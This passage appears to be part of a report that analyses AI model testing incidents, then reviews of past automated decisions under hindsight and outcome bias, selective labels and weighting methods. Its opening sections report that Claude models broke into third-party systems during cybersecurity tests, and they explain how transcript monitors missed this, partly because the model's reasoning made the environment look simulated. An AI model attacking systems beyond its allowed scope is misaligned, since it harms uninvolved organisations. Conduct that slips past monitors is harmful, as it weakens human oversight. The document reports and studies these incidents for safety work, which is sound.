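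The omission is understandable. Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed internet access was possible, but the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which tests had it. In its July account, Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs where Claude "could have obtained internet access". In its September account, it more carefully wrote that it *believed* this about them.

After finding three incidents in tests built by the same partner, Anthropic could have searched every run of that partner's tests. That search would have included the fourth incident, if the decision records identified the partner. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent's search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Publishing early was reasonable because the affected organisations needed to know, but it made the wider search more urgent.

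The fourth incident involved another wrong setting. The model accidentally made its intended target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Partly for this reason, Anthropic considers the fourth incident less concerning than the other three, though the model still attacked third-party systems and hardly considered whether they were unrelated to the exercise.

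Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests outside cybersecurity and tasks used for training. Software first selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The screen found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The screen found all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A screen that catches only 47% of incidents would catch four in a row about one time in 20. These four also came from the same partner's tests, and Anthropic knew about them before it started the wider search. The screen might do worse on other kinds of incidents. Anthropic's conclusion also does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, the company found several wrong settings that models had used, although none had led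 to a break-in outside the test environment.

Reading a sample of the unselected transcripts would reveal little about whether serious incidents remain. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 472 million and found no incidents, there could still be more than 140,000 in the rest. A sample would be more useful for checking the first stage of the screen. Reviewers could compare the sampled transcripts with network logs to see how often the software had missed internet access, which is probably much more common than a break-in.

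### What the known incidents revealed about monitors

Anthropic also used the three July incidents to test its existing monitors. One was an AI model that reads transcripts after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

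Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor miss incidents. It caught the internal model's incident, probably only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed. Running the monitor on both versions of each transcript would probably have caught both incidents, but would have required more computing and produced more false alarms.

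A monitor can also catch every incident and still be useless for choosing which runs to review. The classifiers that block hacking on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three of the July incidents. But the instructions for a capture-the-flag exercise call for an attack, so they trigger the classifiers before the model has done anything. The classifiers would probably select nearly every run in this archive.

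### METR's outside review

In July Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, and by September the two had signed an agreement. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. Preparing for the review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident before METR had reported anything.

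METR's findings on the hacking incidents don't appear to be public yet, although it has published other work on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. In November METR published an 11-week investigation of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

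METR also searched its own archive. On August 31, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. METR did not say in the announcement how many runs the scan covered or how reliably it would detect an incident, and both affect how reassuring the result is.

### How long similar cases went unnoticed

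OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face incident much sooner than Anthropic discovered its own incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites public reporting that OpenAI took roughly a week after the reported escape to discover that its own test was responsible.

| Case | When it happened | Time until the company recognised it | What came before the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 2026 | About a week | Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI |
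| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents | April 2026 | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | About seven months | Staff gathered transcripts for METR |

OpenAI's shorter delay doesn't show that its monitoring was better, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, even if it didn't know whose agents were responsible. In Anthropic's case, two of the three organisations said they had not detected the activity (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The one-week figure also covers only the Hugging Face attack, not the other activity about which OpenAI has since alerted more than 100 groups.

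Extending the comparison to Meta and Google would require the date of each incident and the date the company recognised it. Kumari mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model but gives neither date.

Lowenstein Sandler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each held the main evidence of their own incidents and examined it only after an outside event. Without that event, the evidence might have stayed unread until the company deleted it. Deleting transcripts after six months would have removed the January run before Anthropic found it in August. Screening all new runs every month would limit the delay to about a month, but only for incidents that the screen can detect.

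## Judging an old decision without being misled by its outcome

People often review an old decision because something went wrong, so they usually know the outcome. That exposes them to both hindsight bias and outcome bias, which need different remedies. Telling reviewers how likely the outcome was can correct hindsight bias, but they may still think worse of the decision because it turned out badly.

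### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence giving the event's ending, and different groups read different endings, most of them false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the facts in the account.

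Reading an ending raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 if they had read of a British victory and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha victory.

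In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still gave the known ending an extra 9.2 points. In a third, students tried to predict the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. A reviewer who tries to imagine what the original decision-maker could see has much the same task.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's list of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, includes another failed attempt,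 from 2024, whose topic and wording are so close to the Brazilian paper's that both may describe the same project. The bias is probably real, but an operator can't assume it will be large in every group of reviewers.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the second bias from the first by telling people the odds. In one case, a physician chooses a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

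The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. When someone chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, people rated the choice an average of 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. They even rated the choice of the certain $200 lower if the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

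Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't count, yet those seven also showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Only 44 of them said outcomes shouldn't count, and they were biased too, though probably less so. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that new reviewers already distinguish a bad decision from a bad outcome.

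Knowing the outcome can sway professionals too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent one was made temporary. The 112 anesthesiologists relied on their personal sense of reasonable practice, which left plenty of room for the outcome to influence them. A written rule might leave less, but the study didn't test one.

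Caplan and colleagues' results could reflect either outcome bias or hindsight bias, because a permanent injury may have seemed more foreseeable as well as more serious. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured both biases in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four written cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The doctors rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

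| Case | Outcome shown | Doctors who rated the care adequate | Estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abdominal pain** | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| **Trauma** | Good | 43% | 32% |
| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| **Chest pain** | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

In the fourth case, a headache that the doctor in the story had handled excellently, the outcome made no significant difference to either answer. In the chest-pain case the care was poor, but a good outcome tripled the share of doctors who judged it adequate. Knowing the outcome can therefore make reviewers miss real errors as well as see errors that weren't there. Missing them is a particular danger when a decision was wrong but did no harm.

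### How an ordinary file comes to look like a warning

Suppose an operator's system flags 500 accounts in a year for violent messages. Each user is furious with an employer and has asked about guns, but none has named a date or described a plan. The operator's rule requires evidence of a plan before staff call the police, so staff report nobody. One of the 500 users later attacks a former workplace. Nothing in that user's file set it apart from the others, so as far as anyone could have judged at the time, the chance that this user would attack was one in 500.

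A reviewer who receives only that file reads the question about guns knowing that the user later fired one. The complaints about a manager now seem to identify a target. The reviewer hasn't seen the other 499 files, which contain the same sentences, and so may well conclude that this one contained a clear warning.

Asking the reviewer to estimate the probability of an attack can expose the mistake. An estimate of 10% implies about 50 attackers among the 500 users, but there was only one.

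A reviewer who accepts the 0.2% figure may still condemn the decision because people died. The operator can then ask whether the other 499 decisions were also errors. If the reviewer says yes, the complaint is about the rule. If not, the condemned decision differs from the others only in its outcome.

### When the outcome is evidence of a missed signal

A bad outcome can be some evidence of a careless decision, because careless decisions are more likely to lead to trouble. Baron and Hershey agree that this holds when the decision-maker knew things that the reviewer doesn't, since a bad outcome makes it more likely that those things pointed to danger. If the reviewer has all the information the decision-maker had, the outcome gives no further evidence about the quality of that decision.

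For an AI system, the strength of this evidence depends on the decision record. Suppose the record doesn't show whether a required check ran. Suppose also that the system skips the check in 5% of decisions, and that harm follows 2% of those decisions and 0.2% of the others. Among 100,000 decisions, harm follows 100 of the 5,000 with a skipped check and 190 of the other 95,000. So if harm followed a decision, the chance that the system skipped the check rises from 5% to 34% (100 of 290), which is a good reason to investigate. But if the record shows that the check ran properly, the chance that the system skipped it is zero, however severe the harm.

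Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew, as an operator facing a lawsuit might.

Outcomes can also improve later decisions. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has studied four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. News of another Gurkha victory should raise the judge's estimate of their chances in the next war. Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be this kind of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which the bias appeared together with better estimates for new cases. An operator should use such lessons when it revises its rule, but a decision made under the old rule doesn't become wrong because of them.

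### A procedure that hides the outcome

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can't be swayed by it. Someone who won't judge the decision prepares the files, and the review then follows six steps.

1. Rebuild the file from decision-time information only, including what the required checks would have returned.
2. Remove the outcome and anything that hints at it, such as a legal department's reference number or the account's current status.
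3. Mix the file with similar cases that ended well, for example 19 from the same month with similar scores.
4. Give the whole batch to two reviewers, who work separately and apply the text of the old rule. For each file they choose "sound", "error" or "cannot tell", and estimate how many of 500 users with such a file would do harm.
5. Store both verdicts and the reasons for them where neither reviewer can edit them.
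6. Reveal the outcome, then ask both reviewers what they would decide under today's rule.

The first verdict stays in the log even if a reviewer has second thoughts after learning the outcome. The reviewer can add a note, but must cite a fact in the file that they overlooked or a check that nobody ran, rather than just say that "it should have been obvious."

If reviewers know that every batch contains one disaster, they will look for it, so some batches should contain none. The rest of the batch also helps to interpret the verdict on the disaster. If both reviewers call the decision on the attacker's file an error and pass the other 19, that file probably contained a signal that the system missed. If they call 12 of the 20 decisions errors, the system was generally applying the rule badly. If they pass all 20, the system made no error when it decided, even though an attack followed.

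Judging a decision under both the rule in force at the time and today's rule separates errors from outdated decisions. It can also reveal an old error that today's rule would allow. Suppose the system restricted an account with a score of 0.78 when the threshold was 0.80, and the operator has since lowered the threshold to 0.75. The restriction was an error, even though the operator would impose it today. The operator may not need to change anything for that user, but it still needs to find the fault in its software.

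Using two reviewers helps catch slips, but their rate of agreement can be misleading. If each reviewer marked 10% of files as errors at random, they would agree on 82% of the files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly by both passing them. Agreement about errors is more informative, since two such reviewers would both mark only 1% of files as errors. A third reviewer, who also doesn't know the outcome, can settle disagreements.

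At $12 a reading, it costs $480 for two reviewers to read 20 files, instead of $12 for one person to read one file. That is a small expense when somebody has died, but too much for every routine case. The operator can usually leave out the added cases when reviewing a random sample, because most of the decisions in it have no known outcome and the cases are already mixed.

The procedure also fails when a case is famous, because reviewers will recognise it. Almost anyone at OpenAI would recognise the Tumbler Ridge file, for example. An operator could leave out the famous file and give reviewers only similar ones. If the reviewers would have referred most of those users under the old rule, the decision in the famous case was probably an error too.

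### How well the remedies have worked

AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, advises hospitals not to reveal the outcome to people who classify diagnostic mistakes. It also recommends an independent panel that follows a structured assessment of the process. The Dutch study gives an idea of how much hiding the outcome can help. In the abdominal-pain case, 84% of doctors who saw no outcome found the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who saw a good outcome and 44% of those who saw a bad one. In the chest-pain case, hiding a good outcome cut the share who found the care adequate from 24% to 8%. But these were short cases written for a survey, so the outcome was easy to remove. Removing it from a real file of several hundred messages is much harder.

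Other remedies have a weaker record. When Fischhoff's students were asked to ignore the ending, its effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could be chance. Experience didn't protect the Dutch doctors, whose ratings didn't depend on their years of practice. A more promising result, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, is that Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision. That is a reason to have reviewers write down the case for the original decision before they judge it.

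Rating the same decision under different outcomes may also reduce the outcome's influence on the judgment. In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated each medical case with both endings. They gave the same rating twice in 46% of the pairs, often because they remembered their first answer. Aiyer and colleagues showed each participant only one ending and found larger outcome effects, though they warn against comparing the two designs too closely.

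An operator can measure how much outcomes bias its reviewers by copying Caplan and colleagues' method. It makes two copies of each of 40 practice files, one with a harmless ending and one with a harmful ending, and gives each reviewer only one copy of each file. If reviewers call 10% of decisions errors when the ending is harmless and 30% when it is harmful, up to two-thirds of the errors they report in harmful cases may be due to the ending. The ICO suggests a related form of mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The operator should tell reviewers beforehand that practice files may contain false endings, and should keep these files out of the real log.

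### Asking a newer model to check an older one

People can read only a small part of a large archive, but a newer model can judge every old decision in it. When the newer model disagrees with a decision, that doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Suppose both models are right 95% of the time on 100,000 yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 9,500 decisions, and the older model will be right in about half of those.

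| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model right** | 90,250 | 4,750 |
| **Older model wrong** | 4,750 | 250 |

The models disagree on 9,500 decisions, and the newer model is wrong in half of them. An operator that overturned all 9,500 would correct 4,750 errors and create 4,750 new ones. Comparing the models would not find the remaining 250 errors, because both models give the same wrong answer.

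The comparison is still useful for choosing which decisions people should read. The 9,500 disagreements include 95% of the older model's errors, and reading them takes less than a tenth of the work of reading every decision. A more accurate newer model helps further. If it were right 98% of the time, the models would disagree on 6,800 decisions, and the newer one would be wrong in 28% of them.

But a checker needs to be very accurate if the original decisions were good. The abuse-detection system in the example quarter was right 99.3% of the time. A newer model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would disagree with it about 5,620 times and be wrong in 88% of those cases.

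Real models are unlikely to make independent errors, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. The next table shows how the results for the two 95% models change as the correlation between their errors rises from 0 (independent) towards 1 (identical).

| Correlation | Disagreements | Older model's errors exposed | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 4,750 | 250 |
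| 0.2 | 7,600 | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 4,750 | 2,375 | 2,625 |
| 0.8 | 1,900 | 950 | 4,050 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the models share more than ten times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent, but they also disagree half as often, which can be falsely reassuring. A random sample of 1,000 decisions on which they agree would contain about three errors if their errors were independent and about 28 if the correlation were 0.5, so reading such a sample would reveal the difference.

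Adding more models to vote on each case doesn't help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of language models and found that their votes were not independent, so the size of the jury mattered less than how correlated their errors were. Under a standard formula, the average of n votes with correlation r is about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that above two.

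Shared biases are one likely source of shared errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases in models that evaluate other models' answers, including biases related to length, authority and the order of the options, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. If two models both give too much weight to confident language, a scammer who writes confidently can fool both.

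*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges were less biased, but still biased. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. A reviewer who asks a model to choose between upholding and overturning a decision should therefore try both orders. Withholding the original verdict and asking for a fresh decision is better still. As with replays, borderline cases need several runs.

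### When the model already knows what happened

A newer model may have learned the outcome in training, in which case removing it from the file isn't enough. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested 15 models from seven companies for this kind of hindsight. The models received monthly snapshots of American economic data from January 2005 onwards, each containing only what had been published by that month, and suggested which way markets would move. Jia presented each snapshot in four ways:

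- with its date and background information
- with its date only
- with no date and no background information that would reveal it
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one

Jia then compared how often each model made pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and in 36 calm months. The economic data were the same with and without the date, so if adding the date widened the gap between crisis and calm months, the model must have been using what it had learned about the period.

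The date significantly widened the gap in all six models of the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. In one 2026 model, Qwen3.6-27B, the gap grew by 19.3 percentage points. Size didn't explain the pattern, since the effect appeared in a small 2026 model but not in a much larger one from 2024. Jia couldn't determine what caused the change.

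False dates had even larger effects in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to predict a crisis when the false date fell during one, even though the data came from another time. Its gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the predictions by false date than by true date. A general association between late 2008 and disaster would be enough to produce this effect, so the models weren't necessarily recalling what markets had done.

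Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't solve the problem, just as it didn't for Fischhoff's students. Jia cites an experiment in which models told to ignore everything after a certain date still performed very differently from models that didn't know it. Removing the date helps, but Jia warns that it "removes the trigger, not the knowledge". Other details can also reveal the period. In GPT-5.4-mini, background information accounted for 57% of the total effect and the date for the rest.

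These tests involved famous economic crises, and a model that evaluates account restrictions might behave differently. Most users' later conduct never appears in training data, so a model is likely to have learned the outcome only in publicised cases. But the data may include a lot about the period. Suppose a new kind of charity scam spread in April 2026 and became notorious. A model trained later may detect the scam in a message from March and classify the older system's decision to ignore it as an error, although nobody had heard of the scam then.

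An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a model whose training ended before the outcome, but the cutoff is hard to determine. Jia estimated each model's cutoff as the date after which it could no longer recall market outcomes. Of the seven models with an official cutoff, five had an earlier estimated cutoff, by up to eight months, one had the same cutoff, and one had a cutoff a month later. The official date is therefore usually safer to rely on than the estimate, with a margin of a few months. Even a model with an early cutoff can look up the outcome if it has web access, which several newer services turn on by default.

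The operator can also replace calendar dates with "day 1" and "day 9", and supply the text of the old rule instead of the date when it applied. It can then run the same file with a false date. If the model classifies a message as harmless when the file is dated 2023 and as an obvious scam when the file is dated 2026, its classification depends on the date as well as the message. A full audit with Jia's method cost about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model. The operator should audit the exact version it plans to use, because when Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a different numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6.

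### Testing a model for outcome bias

Even a model that learned nothing about the case in training may judge a decision more harshly if the file mentions the harm that followed. Research on model judges has measured a related weakness called fallacy oversight, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as the tendency to ignore logical errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) included it in an early catalogue of judges' biases. If an account turned out to be abusive, a judge with this weakness might approve the older system's decision to restrict it, even though the system's reason was bad.

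Fallacy oversight differs slightly from outcome bias, because the final answer is part of the work under review, whereas an attack months later is not. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures 12 biases, but outcome bias is not one of them, so an operator that wants to use a model as a reviewer should test for outcome bias directly.

The test is easier to run on a model than on people. A person who has read a file with one outcome will remember it when reading the same file with another, but a model without memory between runs can judge each version afresh. The operator could take 200 old files and have the model judge each one 20 times with no outcome, 20 times with a harmless outcome and 20 times with a harmful one. If the model judges 8% of the decisions to be errors with no outcome and 25% with a harmful one, it has the bias, and the operator should remove outcomes from everything it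 reads.

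## What a later review cannot show

Even a reviewer with a complete file, plenty of time and no knowledge of the outcome may be unable to answer some questions, because the decision itself prevented the evidence from existing. In the example quarter, the system flagged 2,000 accounts and the operator restricted them. A restricted account offers little opportunity for fraud. If none of these accounts were used for fraud in the next six months, the operator could not conclude from this that the restrictions worked, and the owners could not conclude that they had been harmless all along.

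### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "labels" are the outcomes used to evaluate a decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases them on bail.

An operator can test a stricter rule on the accounts it left alone, but it can't test a looser rule on the accounts it restricted. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from advising a company that made very small loans. When a model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether it was right about the borrowers it would have refused. When the model would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment to check.

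An operator that learns only from the errors it can see will keep finding reasons to tighten its rules and will rarely find one to relax them. Missed abuse produces victims and complaints, but a wrongly restricted account often just goes quiet. D'Amour notes that in lending, the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant.

Reviewers can still read the files to find errors made at the time of a decision, but they can't tell from the files whether the rule selects the right accounts.

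### Using differences between decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* works around the missing outcomes by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Its method, contraction, starts with the cases that a lenient decision-maker let through, whose outcomes are known.

Suppose the operator divides its 2,000 flagged accounts at random among ten moderators, who make the final decisions. The most lenient moderator restricts 160 of her 200 accounts and leaves 40 alone. The strictest leaves only ten alone. To compare the model with the strictest moderator, an analyst takes the lenient moderator's 40 unrestricted accounts and has the model restrict the 30 it rates riskiest. The model and the strictest moderator have then each left ten accounts unrestricted, all with known outcomes, and the analyst counts how many in each group did harm.

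*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and reduced crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of the model's predicted risk, an increase of 6.3 points would have been enough for the same reduction.

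That comparison only adds people to the jail, so it uses only observed outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model released some defendants whom judges had jailed. They had to fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. They estimated that the model could cut crime by 24.7% without jailing more people, assuming that judges had not seen signs of danger missing from the data. They found similar results under fairly extreme violations of that assumption, which makes the estimate more credible, but it is still weaker evidence than the first comparison.

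Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed related tools for measuring whether people improve decisions when they override an algorithm. All these methods need people who disagree, so they provide no evidence about the kinds of account that even the most lenient moderator restricts. A system that applies one threshold to everybody also lacks the differences in leniency that these methods rely on.

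A change of threshold can sometimes suggest what restricted accounts would have done without the restriction. When the operator in the example raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 in May, it stops restricting accounts that score between those values, and their conduct suggests what similar accounts would have done in March. The comparison fails if abusers changed their behaviour in the meantime, perhaps because they noticed the new threshold.

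Before any such change, the operator can only set limits on the answer. In the example, 300 of the flagged accounts scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and anywhere from zero to 300 of them would have done harm if left alone. D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the width of this range is proportional to the share of cases that the live system refused and the new one would accept. The operator can narrow the range by running two live systems and randomly dividing cases between them, because some outcomes that one system would have hidden can be observed under the other.

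### Decisions that change their own evidence

An alarm can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give antibiotics early and the patient recovers before any organ is damaged. The record contains an alarm and no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm.

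If 200 of every 1,000 alarms are for patients who would develop sepsis without prompt treatment, 20% of the alarms are right. But if treatment prevents sepsis in half of those patients, only 10% of the alarms will look right. The software appears less accurate as doctors prevent more cases, and if they prevented every case, a reviewer would count all 1,000 alarms as false.

An alarm can also lead doctors to act in ways that later make it look correct. Researchers often identify sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, and doctors who see an alarm may order more of both.

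The sepsis model made by Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, is a well-documented case. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released the first version in 2018 and that hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Independent tests gave very different results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them, by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021 and by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, and then reports its own test of the second version.

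The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues (2024), all predictions | 1 | 0.62 | – |
| Kamran and colleagues (2024), predictions before treatment | 1 | 0.47 | – |
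| Wong and colleagues (2026), alarms visible to staff | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues (2026), scores hidden from staff | 2 | 0.89 | 20% |

The last column isn't fully comparable between versions, because the alarm threshold in the 2021 evaluation caught 33% of sepsis cases, while the 2026 figures are for thresholds that caught 60%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs as high as 0.83 in other tests of version 1.

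Kamran and colleagues' two figures show how much a review's result can depend on when it stops counting predictions. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so once doctors had started treatment, their own suspicion could raise the score. The model did a little better than chance over a whole hospital stay, but no better than chance before treatment, when a warning would have been useful.

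Version 2 did much better on this test. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline before orders for antibiotics or cultures, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

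Wong and colleagues warn that their hospitals were already acting on version 2's alarms, which may have changed doctors' orders and inflated its accuracy. But they also found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level and that all the hospitals had used version 1 for alarms before. These findings offer some reassurance, but the rate could also have stayed steady because the alarms prevented some cases while adding others to the count.

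Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem because their hospitals calculated a score every 15 minutes but hid it from staff, so it couldn't influence treatment. Four in five alarms were still wrong at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. That rate is within the range for hospitals where staff saw the alarms, so prevented illness probably doesn't explain most of version 2's apparent false alarms. The hospitals differed, though. Doctors in the hidden test were also still treating patients on their own suspicion, so some of the "false" alarms may have been right.

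Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently too, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A silent test is much easier before a system goes live. An operator with a new abuse detector could run it for a month without acting on its flags, then see what the flagged accounts did. This would let through no more abuse than before the operator had the detector. Once the operator relies on the detector, ignoring its flags for a month would let through abuse that it now stops.

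A mistaken account restriction can produce evidence that seems to justify it. For example, the system might wrongly restrict a charity's account during a fundraising appeal, and the charity might open a second account to continue the appeal. Another part of the system then detects the second account and logs an attempt to evade a restriction. A later reviewer could read that log entry as confirmation that the charity was dishonest, even though the mistaken restriction led it to open the second account.

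### Weighting the outcomes that exist

When a system sometimes leaves similar accounts alone and sometimes restricts them, statisticians have a standard way to correct for the missing outcomes. They count each observed outcome more heavily the less likely anyone was to observe it, a method called inverse probability weighting:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of flagged accounts, i is one of them, and Σ sums the results over all n accounts. Rᵢ is 1 if the operator left account i alone and 0 if it restricted the account. Yᵢ is 1 if the account went on to do harm and 0 if it didn't. pᵢ is the probability, at the time of the decision, that the operator would leave account i alone. A restricted account adds zero to the sum, so its unknown outcome isn't needed.

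Suppose the operator had made some exceptions at random, more often for flags with lower scores.

| Flags | Number | Chance of being left alone | Left alone | Did harm | Weight (1 ÷ p) | Estimated harmful accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Higher scores | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

The unweighted rate of harm is 84%, or 210 of the 250 accounts left alone. But accounts with lower scores make up four-fifths of that group and only half of all flags. Weighting corrects for this and gives a rate of 90%, or 1,800 harmful accounts out of 2,000.

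The formula doesn't work when p is zero. If the rule restricts every account above the threshold, none of them has an outcome to weight. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. When p is 0.1%, each account represents 1,000, so one fraudster more or less changes the estimate a lot.

The formula also fails when nobody recorded p. Suppose moderators had left 250 accounts alone because the owners seemed honest, rather than by random draw. An analyst might estimate p from the scores and get the same 20% and 5%. But if the moderators judged honesty well, perhaps only 100 of their 200 lower-scoring accounts did harm. The formula would then give 500 + 1,000 harmful accounts, or 75%, and the analyst would think a quarter of the flags were unnecessary when the true figure was a tenth.

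*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the experts knew. If experts always make the same decision for a certain kind of case, the record has no outcomes from the alternative decision to reweight. The paper proposes filling such gaps by treating the experts' consistency as a sign that they were right. That may be reasonable when training a new model, but a retrospective review that did this would be assuming the practice was correct when its purpose is to find out whether it was.

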